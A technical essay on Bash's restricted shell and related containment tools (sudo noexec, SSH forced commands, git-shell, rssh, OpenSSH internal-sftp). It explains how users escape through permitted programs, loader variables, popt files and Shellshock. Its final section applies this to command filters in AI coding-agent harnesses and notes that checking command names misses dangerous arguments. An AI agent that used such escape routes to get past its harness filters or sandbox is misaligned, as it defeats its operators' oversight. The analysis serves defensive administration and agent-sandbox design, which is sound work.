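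Restricted mode doesn't limit processor time or memory. By mistake or on purpose, a user can write an endless loop that keeps a processor busy, or grow a variable until the machine runs short of memory. An administrator can set limits with the `ulimit` builtin in a startup file, and the operating system enforces them. People who share an account can also use Bash's `kill` builtin to stop any of that account's processes, including a colleague's session.

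Since version 5.0, Bash refuses to open network connections itself in restricted mode, but it does not limit the connections that permitted programs make. If the company added `curl`, a program that transfers data to and from web addresses, to the log-reading account, the staff could use it to send a log, or any other file they have permission to read, to another computer.

### How the list of rules grew

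An early, undated GNU manual doesn't include the ban on giving `hash -p` a filename containing a slash or the ban on re-enabling disabled builtins. Both are in *The Restricted Shell* for Bash 3.0, released in 2004. Since then, the list of restrictions has gained two items, and an existing item now covers one more variable.

All three additions came in 2020 or later. Bash 5.1 added `HISTFILE` to the list of fixed variables and the slash rule for `history`, which GNU records among the changes in the first test release of 5.1. *The Restricted Shell* for Bash 5.2 includes both. The ban on `-p` with the `.` builtin came in 2025 with Bash 5.3, which also introduced the option itself, according to GNU's *NEWS 5.3*.

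The developers restricted a new feature of `.` as soon as they released it. The loophole in `history` had existed for many years, and they closed it only after a user reported it. A feature's age is therefore poor evidence that it is safe in restricted mode. The manual's list of restrictions omits the network rule and the check on `BASH_CMDS`.

The manual's description of restricted mode has also become more cautious. The Bash 3.0 edition listed the restrictions but gave no advice on setting up the rest of the account. *The Restricted Shell* for Bash 5.3 calls the mode "only one component of a useful restricted environment" and recommends choosing the programs, starting directory and environment variables carefully. It adds that modern systems have more secure alternatives, such as containers, which separate a group of processes from the rest of the machine.

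The developers of Zsh, another widely used Unix shell, received a report that users could escape its restricted mode through the history builtins. *Security issue in Zsh restricted mode* (Kiddle, 2026) proposed removing the mode altogether. The documentation had warned for six years that this might happen, and nobody argued for keeping it. Zsh's mode had also let users change `BASH_ENV`, which could have given them a way out if they were allowed to run Bash. In February 2026, Kiddle posted a patch that removes the restrictions but keeps the `-r` option, so old commands that use it still work but start an ordinary shell.

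## Why the limits stop at the first program the shell starts

Every rule in restricted mode is a check in Bash's own code. `less`, `tail` and other external programs contain none of those checks. Once Bash has started one of them, only the program's own features and the account's permissions limit what the user can do with it.

### What a child process inherits

When someone on the log-reading account types `less error.log`, Bash first creates a child process that is a copy of itself and is still restricted. The child then makes a system call to run `/opt/logtools/less`, and the operating system clears the child's memory and loads the new program into it. Bash stores its restricted status in a variable, and the child's copy of that variable is erased with the rest of its memory.

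Some settings survive because the operating system holds them, or because Bash passes them on in the environment.

| Setting | Where it is | Effect on a program that the shell starts |
|---|---|---|
| User and file permissions | Operating system | Apply in full |
| Limits from `ulimit` | Operating system | Apply in full |
| Current directory | Operating system | The program starts there but can move |
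| Value of `PATH` | Environment | The program gets a copy, which it can change or ignore |
| Read-only status of `PATH` | Bash's memory | None |
| Rules of restricted mode | Bash's memory | None |

When `less` tries to open a file or start another program, the operating system checks whether the user has permission. It doesn't consider what kind of shell started `less`. A program that the restricted shell allows can therefore start any program the user has permission to execute, including an ordinary Bash.

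The `env` command runs a program with different environment variables. If an administrator permits `env`, the user can run any program, because `env` is a separate program and the shell's rules don't apply to it. This example comes from an edition of Zsh's manual from before the developers removed that shell's restricted mode.

The permitted program can also be a shell. In January 2012, Sarnath K reported to Bash's mailing list that a user of `rbash` could type `bash` and get an unrestricted shell. Jonathan Nieder replied that people typically use `rbash` with a nonstandard PATH. Sarnath K had presumably kept the usual PATH, which includes the directory that holds Bash.

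### Scripts run without the rules

Bash goes further with shell scripts and deliberately turns the restrictions off. Suppose the company adds a script called `oldlog` to `/opt/logtools`, so that staff can read last year's logs:

```
#!/bin/bash
cd /var/log/web/archive
/usr/bin/tail "$1"
```

Bash would reject both commands if staff typed them at their own prompt, but `oldlog january.log` works because the script's first line makes the operating system run it with `/bin/bash`, which starts without restrictions.

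The operating system can't directly run a script that has no such first line, so Bash's child process, still a copy of the restricted shell, reads the script itself. Bash could keep the restrictions in force, but according to GNU, it turns them off in the shell that runs the script.

Lifting the restrictions inside scripts keeps the script menus of 1977 working, but restricted mode then gives no protection against a mistake in a script. If `oldlog` passed its argument to `eval`, a builtin that runs text as a command, users could make the script run any command they liked.

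### The condition for containment

Restricted mode can contain someone who searches for a way out only if no permitted program, with any arguments or input, can start a program outside the permitted set, write a file that something will later run, or change the settings that other programs use.

Input here means anything that affects what the program does, including the keys the user presses while it runs, the files it reads and the environment variables it inherits. An administrator who tries a program once with ordinary arguments has tested very little of this input.

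A program can break the condition without starting anything itself. `cp`, which copies files, could replace a startup file that Bash will run at the next login. `crontab` changes a list of commands that the system runs at set times, normally with an ordinary shell.

Even if nineteen programs meet the condition, a twentieth that can start an ordinary shell lets the user run everything else.

Two programs can also break the condition together. One may save a file, and another may load code from a file the user names. The administrator therefore has to consider what the programs can do together, which gets harder with each program added.

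A user who escapes the restricted shell still has only the account's permissions, as Bob found on RaiderNet. On the log-reading account, that user could run the machine's other programs but couldn't edit the logs.

### Applying the condition to the four programs

`ls`, `tail` and `grep` come close to meeting the condition. They read files or directories and print the results, and none of them has a feature for running a command or saving a file.

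In its usual form, `less` lets users get around the restrictions. Debian's copy of the `less` manual describes features that run a shell command, open the current file in an editor, and save the displayed text to a file. Saving works when the text comes from a pipeline, so a user could pipe the output of `grep` into `less` and save it there, even though restricted mode blocks `>`.

Restricted mode makes `SHELL` read-only, which helps a little because the simplest form of the shell escape runs the program named in that variable and so starts another `rbash`. But users can also give `less` a settings file that changes its keys and the values of the environment variables it uses. Bash does not control what that file contains, so a read-only `SHELL` is not enough to secure `less`.

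`less` has a secure mode for this situation. Setting the variable `LESSSECURE` to 1 disables a dozen features, including running shell commands, opening an editor, using settings files and saving text. However, a second variable, `LESSSECURE_ALLOW`, can turn selected features back on, and Bash's restricted mode protects neither variable. An administrator who relies on these variables has to make sure every `less` the user starts receives the right values.

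It is safer to compile a copy of `less` that is always in secure mode and ignores both variables. If `/opt/logtools` links to that copy, `less` only displays text, and the same conclusion applies to it as to the other three programs.

The staff could no longer use `less` to open a second file from inside the first, or to display compressed logs through a helper program. The administrator would also have to update this copy of `less` separately, because the distribution's updates would replace only the standard one.

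Even `ls` can run code from outside its own program file. Most Linux programs use shared libraries, files of compiled code that the system's loader adds to a program as it starts. Environment variables can make the loader add another library or search a different directory for libraries. In the February 2026 discussion of Zsh's restricted mode, Kiddle called many of these variables "a major flaw with the concept behind a restricted shell".

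Zsh's mode stopped users from changing several loader variables, but Bash's manual has no rule about them. Kiddle thought blocking them was not the shell's job, since they vary considerably between operating systems. He noted that one Linux variable makes the loader write a file, which gets around a ban on writing files. According to Zsh's manual, a variable on GNU systems can also make any program that converts text between character sets run code from a file.

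To run their own code through `ls`, the staff would normally need a file of compiled code on the machine. On the log-reading account they can't write to the starting directory, and none of the four programs would save a file once `less` is secure. The account comes close to meeting the condition if the staff have no other way to put a file on the machine. The administrator could also make the known loader variables read-only in the startup file, and Bash, unlike Zsh, does not let users undo that setting.

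### Programs that fail the condition

In April 2015, someone reported to Bash's mailing list that users could easily get around the restricted shell. Eduardo Bustamante replied that this was not a bug, because the administrator has to provide a PATH containing only secure programs. He named GNU `sed`, `nvi`, `vim`, `ed` and `emacs` as programs to avoid.

Four of these are text editors. `sed` is less obvious, because people mostly use it to replace words in text passing through a pipeline. GNU's version can also run commands and write files, so an administrator who considered only its everyday use would misjudge it.

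An interpreter such as `perl` or `python` runs code in a particular language, so a user who can give it arbitrary code can have it start a shell. Zsh's manual warns that users can affect even a single permitted script through variables such as `PERL5LIB` and `PYTHONPATH`, which set where the interpreter looks for additional code. Bash prevents users from doing the same to its own scripts by making `BASH_ENV` read-only, but it has no such rule for other languages.

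Many programs for reading and writing text have shell escapes. Debian's manual for `sudo`, a program that lets chosen users run commands with another user's permissions, lists editors, pagers, mail programs and terminal programs as common examples. Shell escapes are useful because someone writing a message may want to check a date or sort a list without closing the editor.

Some editors can switch their shell escapes off. Vim, an extended version of `vi`, has a restricted mode that blocks shell commands and several built-in programming languages. However, a user may still find a loophole, because running a shell command "has only been made difficult", according to the manual text in Moolenaar (2022), *Patch 8.2.4282*.

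Vim's restricted mode has had such loopholes. Red Hat's *CVE-2019-20807* records that users could still run some system commands from it, and warns administrators not to assume that the mode blocks such commands completely. *Commit* (Brabandt, 2026) describes another gap, which Vim's developers fixed in March 2026. With certain settings, Vim compared two files by starting a separate program, even in restricted mode. The fix added a check to the function that does this.

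Vim's restricted mode has the same weakness as Bash's, since its developers have to remember to add a check to each feature that can start a program. Moolenaar's patch turns the mode on automatically when `SHELL` ends in `nologin` or `false`, which administrators use for accounts without a login shell, but not when it ends in `rbash`. A user who types `vim` on a restricted account therefore gets the ordinary editor unless the administrator has arranged for Vim to start in restricted mode.

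Other programs let users get around the limits through the helpers they start. `systemctl status` reports whether a service such as a web server is running, and many administrators would consider it harmless. If the report is too long for the terminal window, `systemctl` shows it in `less`. According to NVD's *CVE-2023-26604*, versions of systemd before 247 did not set `LESSSECURE` when they started `less`. A user with permission to run only this command as root, the account with full control of the machine, could therefore start other programs as root from inside `less`. An administrator who tested the command in a large window might not have seen `less` at all.

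### The manual's advice on the rest of the account

In 2015, Bustamante suggested that Bash's manual should perhaps explain how to choose programs for a restricted account. By May 2019, Ramey had added advice on setting up such an account. That month, in *warnings about restricted shell*, Chazelas (2019) recommended the advice to Zsh's developers as a more concise version of the warnings he was proposing for their manual. This advice is now the only guidance in Bash's manual on making restricted mode useful, and each measure in it deals with a different kind of escape.

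| Advice | What it is meant to prevent | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Set `PATH` so that users can run only a few verified programs | Starting shells, interpreters and programs with shell escapes | Features that the administrator missed |
| Start the user in a non-writable directory other than the home directory | Creating or changing files there by plain name | Writing elsewhere through a permitted program |
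| Do not let the restricted shell run scripts | Using the unrestricted shell that Bash starts for a script | Escapes through compiled programs |
| Clean variables such as `VISUAL` and `PAGER` | Making a program start an unexpected editor or pager | Values that the user sets after login |
| Allow no symbolic links in the starting directory | Writing to a file elsewhere under a name with no slash | Permitted programs that accept full paths |

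The advice on programs matters most, and it is also the hardest to follow. GNU asks for "verified" commands and warns about shell escapes, but doesn't explain how to verify a command. To verify `less`, an administrator would have to read a long manual and notice every feature that starts a program. At least six environment variables can affect which program `less` starts, and restricted mode protects only `SHELL` of them.

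At login, Bash looks for several personal startup files and runs the first one it can read. Making one of them read-only may not be enough if users can create files in the home directory, because they could add another that Bash reads instead. Users should therefore start in a different directory, and the home directory should also be non-writable if any permitted program can save files.

The development version of *The Restricted Shell* warns about symbolic links. That warning depends on the directory advice, because users who could write to the starting directory could create such links themselves.

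GNU's advice against scripts conflicts with the design Bash still supports, and it would rule out McFerrin's argument-checking scripts. An administrator who follows the advice needs another way to check arguments, such as a small compiled program.

Checking arguments by pattern can also fail. In an example from the `sudo` manual, a rule ending in `*` appears to let users print only files whose names begin with `/var/log/messages`, but because the `*` also matches spaces, a user can add a second file name, such as that of the file holding the system's encrypted passwords. The manual recommends a scripting language for any check that isn't simple. A carefully written script may therefore be safer than giving users the program itself, even though Bash runs the script without restrictions.

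Many programs use the variables `VISUAL` and `PAGER` to choose which editor or pager to start. Cleaning these variables at login is not enough, because restricted mode lets users set them again at the prompt. The administrator would also have to make them read-only, along with any other variables that the permitted programs use.

### How far a careful set-up can go

Bash's developers tend to treat escapes through permitted programs as set-up mistakes. Rik Farrow, who looked after an AT&T 3B2 computer in the late 1980s, recalled that several of its accounts had the restricted shell. These worked well enough unless someone used `su`, which starts a shell as another user, and got a root shell. Ramey (2025), in *"Webster's Second on the Head of a Pin"?*, called this "an administrator problem". He wrote that setting up a restricted shell includes creating a directory of the necessary programs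 and setting PATH to match.

This is a reasonable defence where users need only a handful of simple programs. The staff on the log-reading account only need to read text. An administrator can study the manuals for four programs, compile a secure `less`, fix the relevant variables and make sure the staff can't write files anywhere useful. A curious member of staff would probably fail to escape the restrictions. Someone who searched for a way out would need a setting that the administrator had missed, or an error in Bash or one of the four programs.

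CVE-2019-9924 was one such error. It let users start any program through Bash itself, so it would have defeated this account however carefully the administrator had chosen the programs. Programs also gain new features. Recent versions of `less` can open links inside a file by running a command, which an administrator who had checked an older version would have to notice. The secure mode of `less` blocks this feature, which is another reason to prefer it to a list of forbidden keys.

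The defence is much weaker when people need to write documents, send mail or manage a server. The `sudo` manual calls permitting only programs without shell escapes "often unworkable", because so many programs have them.

In its statement on CVE-2019-9924, Red Hat warns against relying on a restricted shell alone, because the shell is very hard to configure properly and there are several ways around it. The log-reading account avoids much of the configuration difficulty, but it is still exposed to undiscovered errors in Bash, so file permissions still matter.

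Developers who agree about these weaknesses have disagreed about whether to keep the feature. In 2013, a correspondent on Bash's mailing list argued that it would be better to remove the mode if people relied on it for security it didn't provide. Ramey (2013) was comfortable leaving it in place and letting users or distributions disable it.

Zsh's developers removed their shell's restricted mode in a change dated 14 April 2026, citing the many potential ways out of it and more secure alternatives such as containers. Two months earlier, Zsh developer Bart Schaefer could think of only one reason to keep the mode, "accident prevention", and compared it to the `noclobber` setting, which protects existing files. That fairly describes what the mode does for someone who makes a mistake, but it understates the protection for the log-reading account, where a good choice of programs would also stop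 most people who tried the obvious ways out.

### Sudo's `noexec` option

`sudo` has a more serious version of the same problem. An administrator may let someone run a single program as root, but that program can then start others, also as root. To prevent this, the administrator can avoid allowing programs with shell escapes or use the `noexec` option, which lets a program run but stops it from starting others.

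`noexec` originally worked by replacing the library functions that programs use to start other programs. `sudo` sets `LD_PRELOAD`, one of the loader variables that worried Kiddle, so that the loader adds a library to the permitted program. The replacement functions in this library always return an error, so if the user tries to start a shell from `less`, the attempt fails.

This approach depends on replacing every function that can start a program, and `sudo`'s developers missed some. According to one Sudo advisory, a program could run commands through the common functions `system()` and `popen()` in versions 1.6.8 to 1.8.14p3. According to another, versions 1.6.8 to 1.8.18 did not replace `wordexp()`, which expands text much as a shell does and can run commands in the process.

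In October 2016, *sudo changeset 10669:59d76bdc0f0c* (Miller, 2016) added a stronger method for Linux. A program must make a system call to run another program, and `sudo` can now have the operating system block the two system calls that do this. The block covers every library function that depends on those calls, including any the developers overlooked.

Miller's method still needed `LD_PRELOAD`. If `sudo` blocked these system calls before starting the permitted program, it couldn't start that program either, so the special library applies the block from inside the new process. A program that doesn't use shared libraries never loads the library. Miller noted that the existing problem with 32-bit programs on 64-bit systems also remained.

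With `noexec`, an ordinary `less` could not start a shell, an editor or a helper program, whatever settings the user gave it. It could still save text to a file, and as root it could write almost anywhere. The `sudo` manual says that restricting shell escapes is "not a panacea" because a program running as root can change or overwrite files without starting another program. `noexec` is also too strict for programs that need helpers to do their ordinary work.

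`sudo` has an option called `intercept` that covers programs Bash's rules can't reach, including those the user starts from a shell or editor. It checks each new program against the administrator's rules before letting it start. But it can't intercept a shell's builtins or stop a shell from reading and writing sensitive files. Some programs don't work properly with it, and one of its two methods leaves a short interval in which a user might change a command after `sudo` has approved it.

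For editing files, the manual recommends `sudoedit` instead. It makes a temporary copy of the file and opens it in the user's chosen editor with the user's own permissions. When the user finishes, `sudoedit` updates the original. The editor never runs as root, so its shell escape gives the user no additional permissions.

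## Restricted login shells for automated file transfer

The staff who use the log-reading account need a command prompt because nobody can predict which part of a log they will want to see. A backup job runs the same command every night, so it doesn't need one. Neither does a mirror, a machine that keeps an up-to-date copy of another machine's files. In code hosting, programmers' computers send changes to a central server and fetch other people's changes from it. Backup jobs, mirrors and programmers' computers usually connect over SSH, a protocol for running commands on another machine through an encrypted connection, and each needs only one or two commands on that machine.

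No one is there to type a password for an unattended job, so it normally logs in with a key file stored on the machine where it runs. Anyone who steals the file can log in to the server as the job. *Forced Commands*, a page in the manual for the commercial SSH server SSH Tectia, therefore advises administrators to tie each such key to one command, so that a thief could use the key to run only that command.

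### How a remote command reaches the server

Suppose the company with the web server wants a backup machine in another building to copy the logs each night. The backup machine is the client because it starts the connection. It sends the text of a command, which might run `rsync`, a program that can save time by copying only the changed parts of files.

On the server, this text is received by `sshd`, part of the OpenBSD project's OpenSSH, the usual SSH software on Linux. According to its manual page, OpenBSD's *sshd*, the program runs every command through the account's login shell. It passes the text to the shell after the option `-c`, which makes a shell run one command and exit.

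An administrator can configure `sshd` to ignore the command a client sends and run a chosen one instead, or replace the login shell with a program that examines the client's command and refuses anything unexpected. `rbash` could be that program, but a login shell that only has to run one command gains nothing from Bash's variables, loops and dozens of builtins.

### Forced commands

The first method is called a forced command. The `sshd` manual gives this example of a line from the file that lists an account's keys, with the key itself left out:

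```
restrict,command="dump /home" ssh-rsa ...
```

When a client logs in with this key, `sshd` runs `dump /home` to back up the home directories, regardless of what command the client sent. The `ForceCommand` setting in the server's configuration file can do the same for a whole account or group of accounts.

With a fixed command like this one, the administrator doesn't have to check the command the client requests. The client can still affect the result through the data it sends, so the program must handle any input safely. `sshd` saves the requested command in the variable `SSH_ORIGINAL_COMMAND`, and some administrators force a script that reads this variable to choose among several operations. A mistake in how the script interprets that text could let the client run something else.

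A forced command does not stop a client from asking `sshd` to forward network connections, so someone with a stolen backup key might use the server to reach machines that accept connections only from inside the company. The word `restrict` in the example turns off forwarding and several other features, and it will include any restrictions that later versions add. `ForceCommand` does not turn off forwarding, and the developers added a warning about this to the manual in version 10.3, in April 2026 (OpenSSH, 2026).

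Users could sometimes bypass forced commands too. At login, `sshd` could run `~/.ssh/rc` even when the administrator had set `ForceCommand`, so a user who could write to that file could run any command. Red Hat's *CVE-2008-1657* lists OpenSSH 4.4 and later versions before 4.9 as affected. The developers had documented this behaviour, but in OpenSSH's *release 4.9* (2008) they called it "an unsafe default" and stopped `sshd` from running the file when `ForceCommand` was set. For a command tied to a single key, the administrator has to turn the file off separately, which the `restrict` option now does.

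In September 2014, a flaw in Bash called Shellshock let SSH clients bypass many forced commands. When Bash imported a function from the environment at startup, it also ran any commands that followed the definition. `sshd` put the client's text in `SSH_ORIGINAL_COMMAND` before starting the login shell, so if that shell was Bash, a client could run other commands before the forced one. Solar Designer (2014), in *CVE-2014-6271*, confirmed this on 24 September, the day the flaw became public. Clearing the variable at the start of the forced command did not help, because Bash had already read it. On the OpenSSH mailing list, mancha (2014), in *Bash vuln. can affect OpenSSH*, warned that clients might also exploit the flaw through `TERM`, the variable that describes their terminal. Red Hat's security advisory, *RHSA-2014:1293* (2014), rated the flaw critical. The company's *bash specially crafted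 environment variables code injection attack* (2014) explained that some Git and Subversion servers were at risk, but that ordinary SSH accounts were not, because their users could already run commands. The first fix was incomplete, and Red Hat released another two days later.

### git-shell

A code-hosting server needs more than one fixed command, because programmers both send and fetch changes. Git, which most of them use to track versions of their code, comes with a login shell for this purpose, called `git-shell`. According to Git's manual, `git-shell` accepts three of Git's server commands, which receive changes, send changes, and send a packaged copy of the files. Each takes one argument, the location of a repository (a project's files and their history). `git-shell` can also imitate a server for CVS, an older version-control system. It refuses other commands and by default does not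 offer a prompt.

An administrator can let `git-shell` run additional commands by putting programs in a `git-shell-commands` directory in the account's home directory. Hosting services can use this to let people create or rename repositories. Creating the directory also turns on an interactive prompt, unless the administrator adds a program that rejects interactive logins. Each added program must safely handle any arguments the client supplies, and users must not be able to add programs themselves.

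Even one argument can make an allowed command unsafe. In CVE-2017-8386, `git-shell` accepted a repository name that began with a dash, and the Git command it started could treat that name as an option. Git's developers fixed this by rejecting such names. They could do this in one place because `git-shell` starts only a few commands, all from the same project.

### What rssh checked

Derek Martin's `rssh` tried to do the same for several programs written by others. It allowed `scp` and `sftp`, which copy files over SSH, as well as `rsync`, the version-control system CVS, and `rdist`, which keeps files identical on several machines. In April 2009, Debian's version began allowing the server for Subversion, another version-control system (Allbery 2009, *Accepted rssh 2.3.2-9*).

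The administrator made `rssh` the account's login shell and chose the permitted programs in a configuration file, which had a separate keyword for each. If the file permitted none of them, `rssh` locked the user out, according to the configuration manual distributed by Ubuntu. Ubuntu's *rssh*, the manual for the shell itself, describes several checks on the text that `sshd` passed to it:

- `rssh` rejected any text that did not have the form a permitted program's client would send.
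- It rejected syntax that would make an ordinary shell run a further command.
- From version 2.2.3, it looked for options that could make the permitted program start another one.
- It started the program from a location fixed when someone compiled `rssh`, without searching PATH.

Users of `rssh` had no prompt, no builtins and no PATH to change, so most of the escapes that Bash's rules address did not arise. However, older versions of OpenSSH let users set environment variables in a file in their home directory, including loader variables that can add code to a program as it starts. Martin therefore made `rssh` statically linked by default from version 0.9.3. OpenSSH 3.5 later turned that file off by default.

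The manual listed no bugs, but it warned that changes in the permitted programs could open a way around even a bug-free `rssh`. CVS was a known problem because anyone who can update a CVS repository can upload a program to it, and several CVS features would run that program. Martin kept CVS among the permitted programs only because administrators could combine it with `chroot`, an operating-system feature that makes a process treat one directory as the top of the file system. A CVS user could still get a shell, but that shell could not reach files outside the directory.

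### Options that start programs

`rsync` and `scp` run on both ends of a transfer. The copy on the user's computer starts an SSH program to connect to the server, where a second copy exchanges files with the first. A file-transfer account needs only the server role, but the program on the server can perform either role, and the client's options determine which one it performs.

When run as a client, `rsync` lets its user choose which program to connect with, and SSH programs have settings that make them run local commands. This is useful and harmless on a person's own computer, where that person can run commands anyway. But if a client can pass the same options to a server, the server may start a program that the administrator never permitted, even though the command still begins with `rsync` or `scp`. Checking the command's name is therefore not enough to meet the condition for containment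 that applies to Bash's restricted mode. Command filters for AI agents have the same problem with arguments.

The natural remedy is to check the options as well, but the checking program must then interpret the command line exactly as the permitted program will. Martin considered a complete parser for each program well beyond the scope of his project. His simpler parser sometimes refused harmless commands, and the workaround given in the manual was to write the options separately.

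`rssh` blocked `rsync`'s `-e` option because it names the program to connect with. Version 3 of `rsync` also began using `-e` to send the server the client's protocol version, so `rssh` blocked ordinary transfers. In March 2008, Allbery changed Debian's version of `rssh` to allow `-e` when `rsync` was running as a server and the option contained a protocol version (*Accepted rssh 2.3.2-6*, 2008).

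### The flaws of early 2019

In January 2019, the security team of ESnet, a network that connects American research laboratories, found that `rssh` did not adequately check what it passed to `scp`. According to Debian's *DLA 1650-1*, the flaw, CVE-2019-1000018, let a user who was supposed only to transfer files run any shell command.

Russ Allbery, who maintained the Debian package of `rssh`, uploaded a new version on 29 January and listed its changes (Allbery, 2019). For `scp`, `rssh` would now accept only the options that `scp` uses as a server, and only one further argument. This was an allowlist, whereas the earlier checks had mostly looked for options known to be dangerous. For `rsync`, the first argument had to be the one that puts it in server mode, which should stop it from starting its own connection.

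The third change fixed an older mistake that made `rssh` skip all its argument checks if an administrator had turned on `chroot`. The manual recommended `chroot` as an additional safeguard, so administrators who followed the advice lost the argument checks without knowing it. In some configurations, a client could then run commands inside the `chroot` directory. Allbery had missed the mistake because he did not use `chroot` himself, and he learned of it from a private message.

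Allbery wrote at the time that he had probably closed the obvious routes but was not convinced he had found the rest. Four days later, on 2 February, Muehlenhoff (2019) announced two more flaws in *DSA 4382-1*, both in the `rsync` support and discovered by Nick Cleaton.

The first, CVE-2019-3463, was that `rssh` let a client pass arguments to `rsync` that made it run as a permanent server, with settings from a file the client had chosen. Those settings can specify a program for `rsync` to run.

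The second, CVE-2019-3464, involved the environment. Debian's `rsync` reads its options with a library called `popt`, which looks for a settings file in the home directory given by the variable `HOME`. That file can make `popt` run a program or redefine a harmless option to do something dangerous. A client who could upload files to the home directory could put such a file there and then make an ordinary transfer. `rssh` could not detect the attack by checking the command for that second transfer.

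Allbery (2019), in *rssh vulnerabilities in rsync support*, admitted that he had not known `popt` existed. He had missed it in the long `rsync` manual and had not studied the libraries the program used. His fix removed `HOME` from the environment, but he called this fragile because a later version of `popt` might find the home directory another way. He thought it safer to make the home directory non-writable, which an administrator could do but `rssh` could not.

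The same update fixed a mismatch in how `rssh` and `rsync` parsed options. Many programs treat two dashes on their own (`--`) as the end of the options. If a client supplied them as the value of another option, `rssh` would stop checking while `rsync` continued to read options. After the update, `rssh` no longer stopped at the dashes.

The stricter checks also broke legitimate transfers. Users lost `scp`'s `-3` option, which copies files between two remote machines through the user's own. Debian later had to permit two option combinations that libssh2, a widely used programming library, sends when it copies files with `scp`. Debian's *Information on source package rssh* lists four security updates from this period and three more to fix what those had broken.

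### The maintainers' verdicts

On 23 January, before Cleaton's discoveries, Martin wrote that people should from then on consider `rssh` "insecurable, and unmaintained" for serious security use. He doubted that a workable general solution existed, because the operating system, OpenSSH and the permitted programs all kept gaining features. Users had continually asked him to support more programs, most of which he thought were obviously impossible to secure, and he regretted giving in to requests for CVS and `rsync`.

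Allbery had received many such requests too. He agreed to add Subversion's server, then refused all the others. After the second set of flaws, he urged everyone to stop using `rssh`, describing the permitted programs as "working directly against its security model". His experience supports this view. He was checking `rsync`'s arguments closely that week, but the flaw was in `popt`, a library he had never heard of.

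Allbery thought `rssh` had been of some use. He had used it for years, mostly for internal backups, as an extra barrier between machines that already partly trusted each other. If one of them misbehaved, `rssh` might limit the damage. That is much easier than containing a stranger who is trying to escape the restrictions.

Allbery had planned to ask for the package's removal before Debian's next stable release, so that he would not have to support it for another few years. Debian's *News for package rssh* shows that Debian removed `rssh` from unstable, its development version, on 5 March 2019, and from testing, which was to become the next release, on 6 March. Allbery continued to fix the package in the existing stable release, as he had promised. According to *rssh*, Debian's current page for the package, it is not part of any Debian distribution.

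The two maintainers also discussed replacements. The only similar program Martin knew of, `scponly`, seemed to have gone even longer without an update. Allbery looked at GNU's `rush`, which lets administrators write their own rules for accepting commands, but doubted that anyone could write rules good enough to make it safe. He was more hopeful about `rrsync`, a script that comes with `rsync`, and said it might be safe. It handles only `rsync`, parses the whole command line, and tries to keep transfers within one directory.

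### OpenSSH's built-in file server

Martin thought a robust solution would have to come from OpenSSH's developers, working on their own tools. They had already produced one for SFTP, which he gave as one reason he had lost interest in `rssh`. SFTP is a protocol for working with files over SSH. The client sends separate requests for operations such as opening a file, reading part of it, renaming it or listing a directory.

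OpenSSH 4.9, released in March 2008, could handle these requests inside `sshd` itself. The same release let administrators confine a session to one directory with `chroot`. The company could use both features for its nightly copy by adding these lines to the server's configuration:

```
Match User logbackup
    ChrootDirectory /var/log/web
    ForceCommand internal-sftp -R
    DisableForwarding yes
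```

The first line limits the others to the `logbackup` account. `ChrootDirectory` makes `/var/log/web` the top of the file system for that account, and `ForceCommand` starts the built-in file server whatever the client requests. With `-R`, the server refuses every request that would change a file, according to OpenSSH's *sftp-server*. OpenBSD's *sftp-server* also documents options for allowing or refusing particular kinds of request.

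This arrangement requires less trust than `rssh` because the client never supplies a command line. SFTP requests contain file names and data, and the file server accepts no request to run a program. If the company allowed uploads, a client could store a program in the directory but could not ask the file server to start it. The server also needs no shell, `rsync` or libraries inside the directory. OpenBSD's *sshd_config*, the manual for the configuration file, confirms that the built-in server requires no supporting files there, while an interactive session needs at least a shell and several device files.

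The operating system enforces the directory limit, so the file server does not have to recognize every dangerous name. If a client requests `/etc/passwd`, the operating system looks for that name inside `/var/log/web`. At the start of each session, `sshd` checks that root owns every directory in the path and that no other account can write to any of them. An account that accepts uploads therefore needs a writable subdirectory. According to the manual, other programs on the machine must not be able to rearrange the directory, because `sshd` cannot detect every unsafe arrangement.

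| Method | What the client can choose | What the administrator has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed forced command | Data sent to one program | The program's handling of that data |
| `git-shell` | One of a few Git commands and a repository | Git's server commands and any added programs |
| `rssh` | A permitted program and many of its options | Each program's options, settings files and libraries |
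| Built-in SFTP with `chroot` | File requests | `sshd`, the directory's permissions and the operating system |

The built-in server has had faults too. Until version 10.4, released in July 2026, OpenSSH silently dropped any options after the ninth argument to `internal-sftp`. If an administrator had put `-R` after that point, the account could have changed files that it was only supposed to read. The client could still reach only the chosen directory, because `ChrootDirectory` is a separate setting. The same release fixed a bug that kept `DisableForwarding` from turning off one kind of network tunnel, which administrators would have had to enable first.

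Unlike `rsync`, SFTP does not work out which parts of a large file have changed, so the nightly copy might become too slow as the company's logs grew. For that case, Allbery suggested ignoring the client's command and always starting `rsync` in server mode with the same standard options. The company could do this with a forced command. It would still have to make the account's home directory non-writable, because `rsync` might read a `popt` settings file there even if the client could not choose any options.

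## Allowlists and denylists for commands written by AI agents

A forced command suits a backup job because the job never has to run anything else. An AI agent that works on software needs much more freedom. It may search the code, install a library, run the tests and, if one fails, try something nobody predicted. Its users have to decide from a command's text whether it is safe. Martin found this problem unmanageable in `rssh`, and the agent's users face it for nearly every program on the machine.

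### From the model to the shell

A language model produces only text. Another program, often called a harness, gives the model a task, finds any command in its reply and passes that command to a shell. The harness then sends the output back to the model, which writes the next command. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the open-source OpenCode all work this way.

*Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation* (2026), a paper on training such agents, describes a harness that runs a command in a child process, under operating-system limits and in the task's working directory. The harness passes the model's text to `/bin/bash -c`, much as `sshd` passes on the text that a client sends. If the command takes too long, the parent process ends the whole session.

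A command filter checks a command's text before the harness starts a shell. The small filter in that paper rejects text that matches known patterns for deleting whole directory trees or for a fork bomb, a command that keeps starting copies of itself until the machine runs out of resources. The operating system already prevents the agent from writing outside its working directory, so the filter targets commands that could still do damage inside it.

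*FailureMem* (2026) describes a software-repair agent with a much stricter filter, because the agent needs the shell only to read code. The harness blocks background commands and command substitution, in which the shell inserts one command's output into another. It allows pipelines and several commands on one line but checks each part separately. It also blocks `cd`, as restricted Bash does, but for a different reason. Each command runs in a new process, so a change of directory would not last and would confuse an agent that relied on it.

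### Checking text before the shell changes it

Restricted Bash checks a command name after expanding it, but a filter has to check the command before expansion. If the text contains a variable or a filename pattern, the filter must either predict the expansion or treat the command as doubtful.

| | Command filter | Restricted mode |
|---|---|---|
| When it checks | Before the shell starts | After expansion, as Bash carries out each command |
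| What it can check | The whole text, including arguments | Command names, redirections and the use of certain builtins |
| Possible results | Allow, block or ask a person | Allow or refuse |
| Effect on a program once it is running | None | None |

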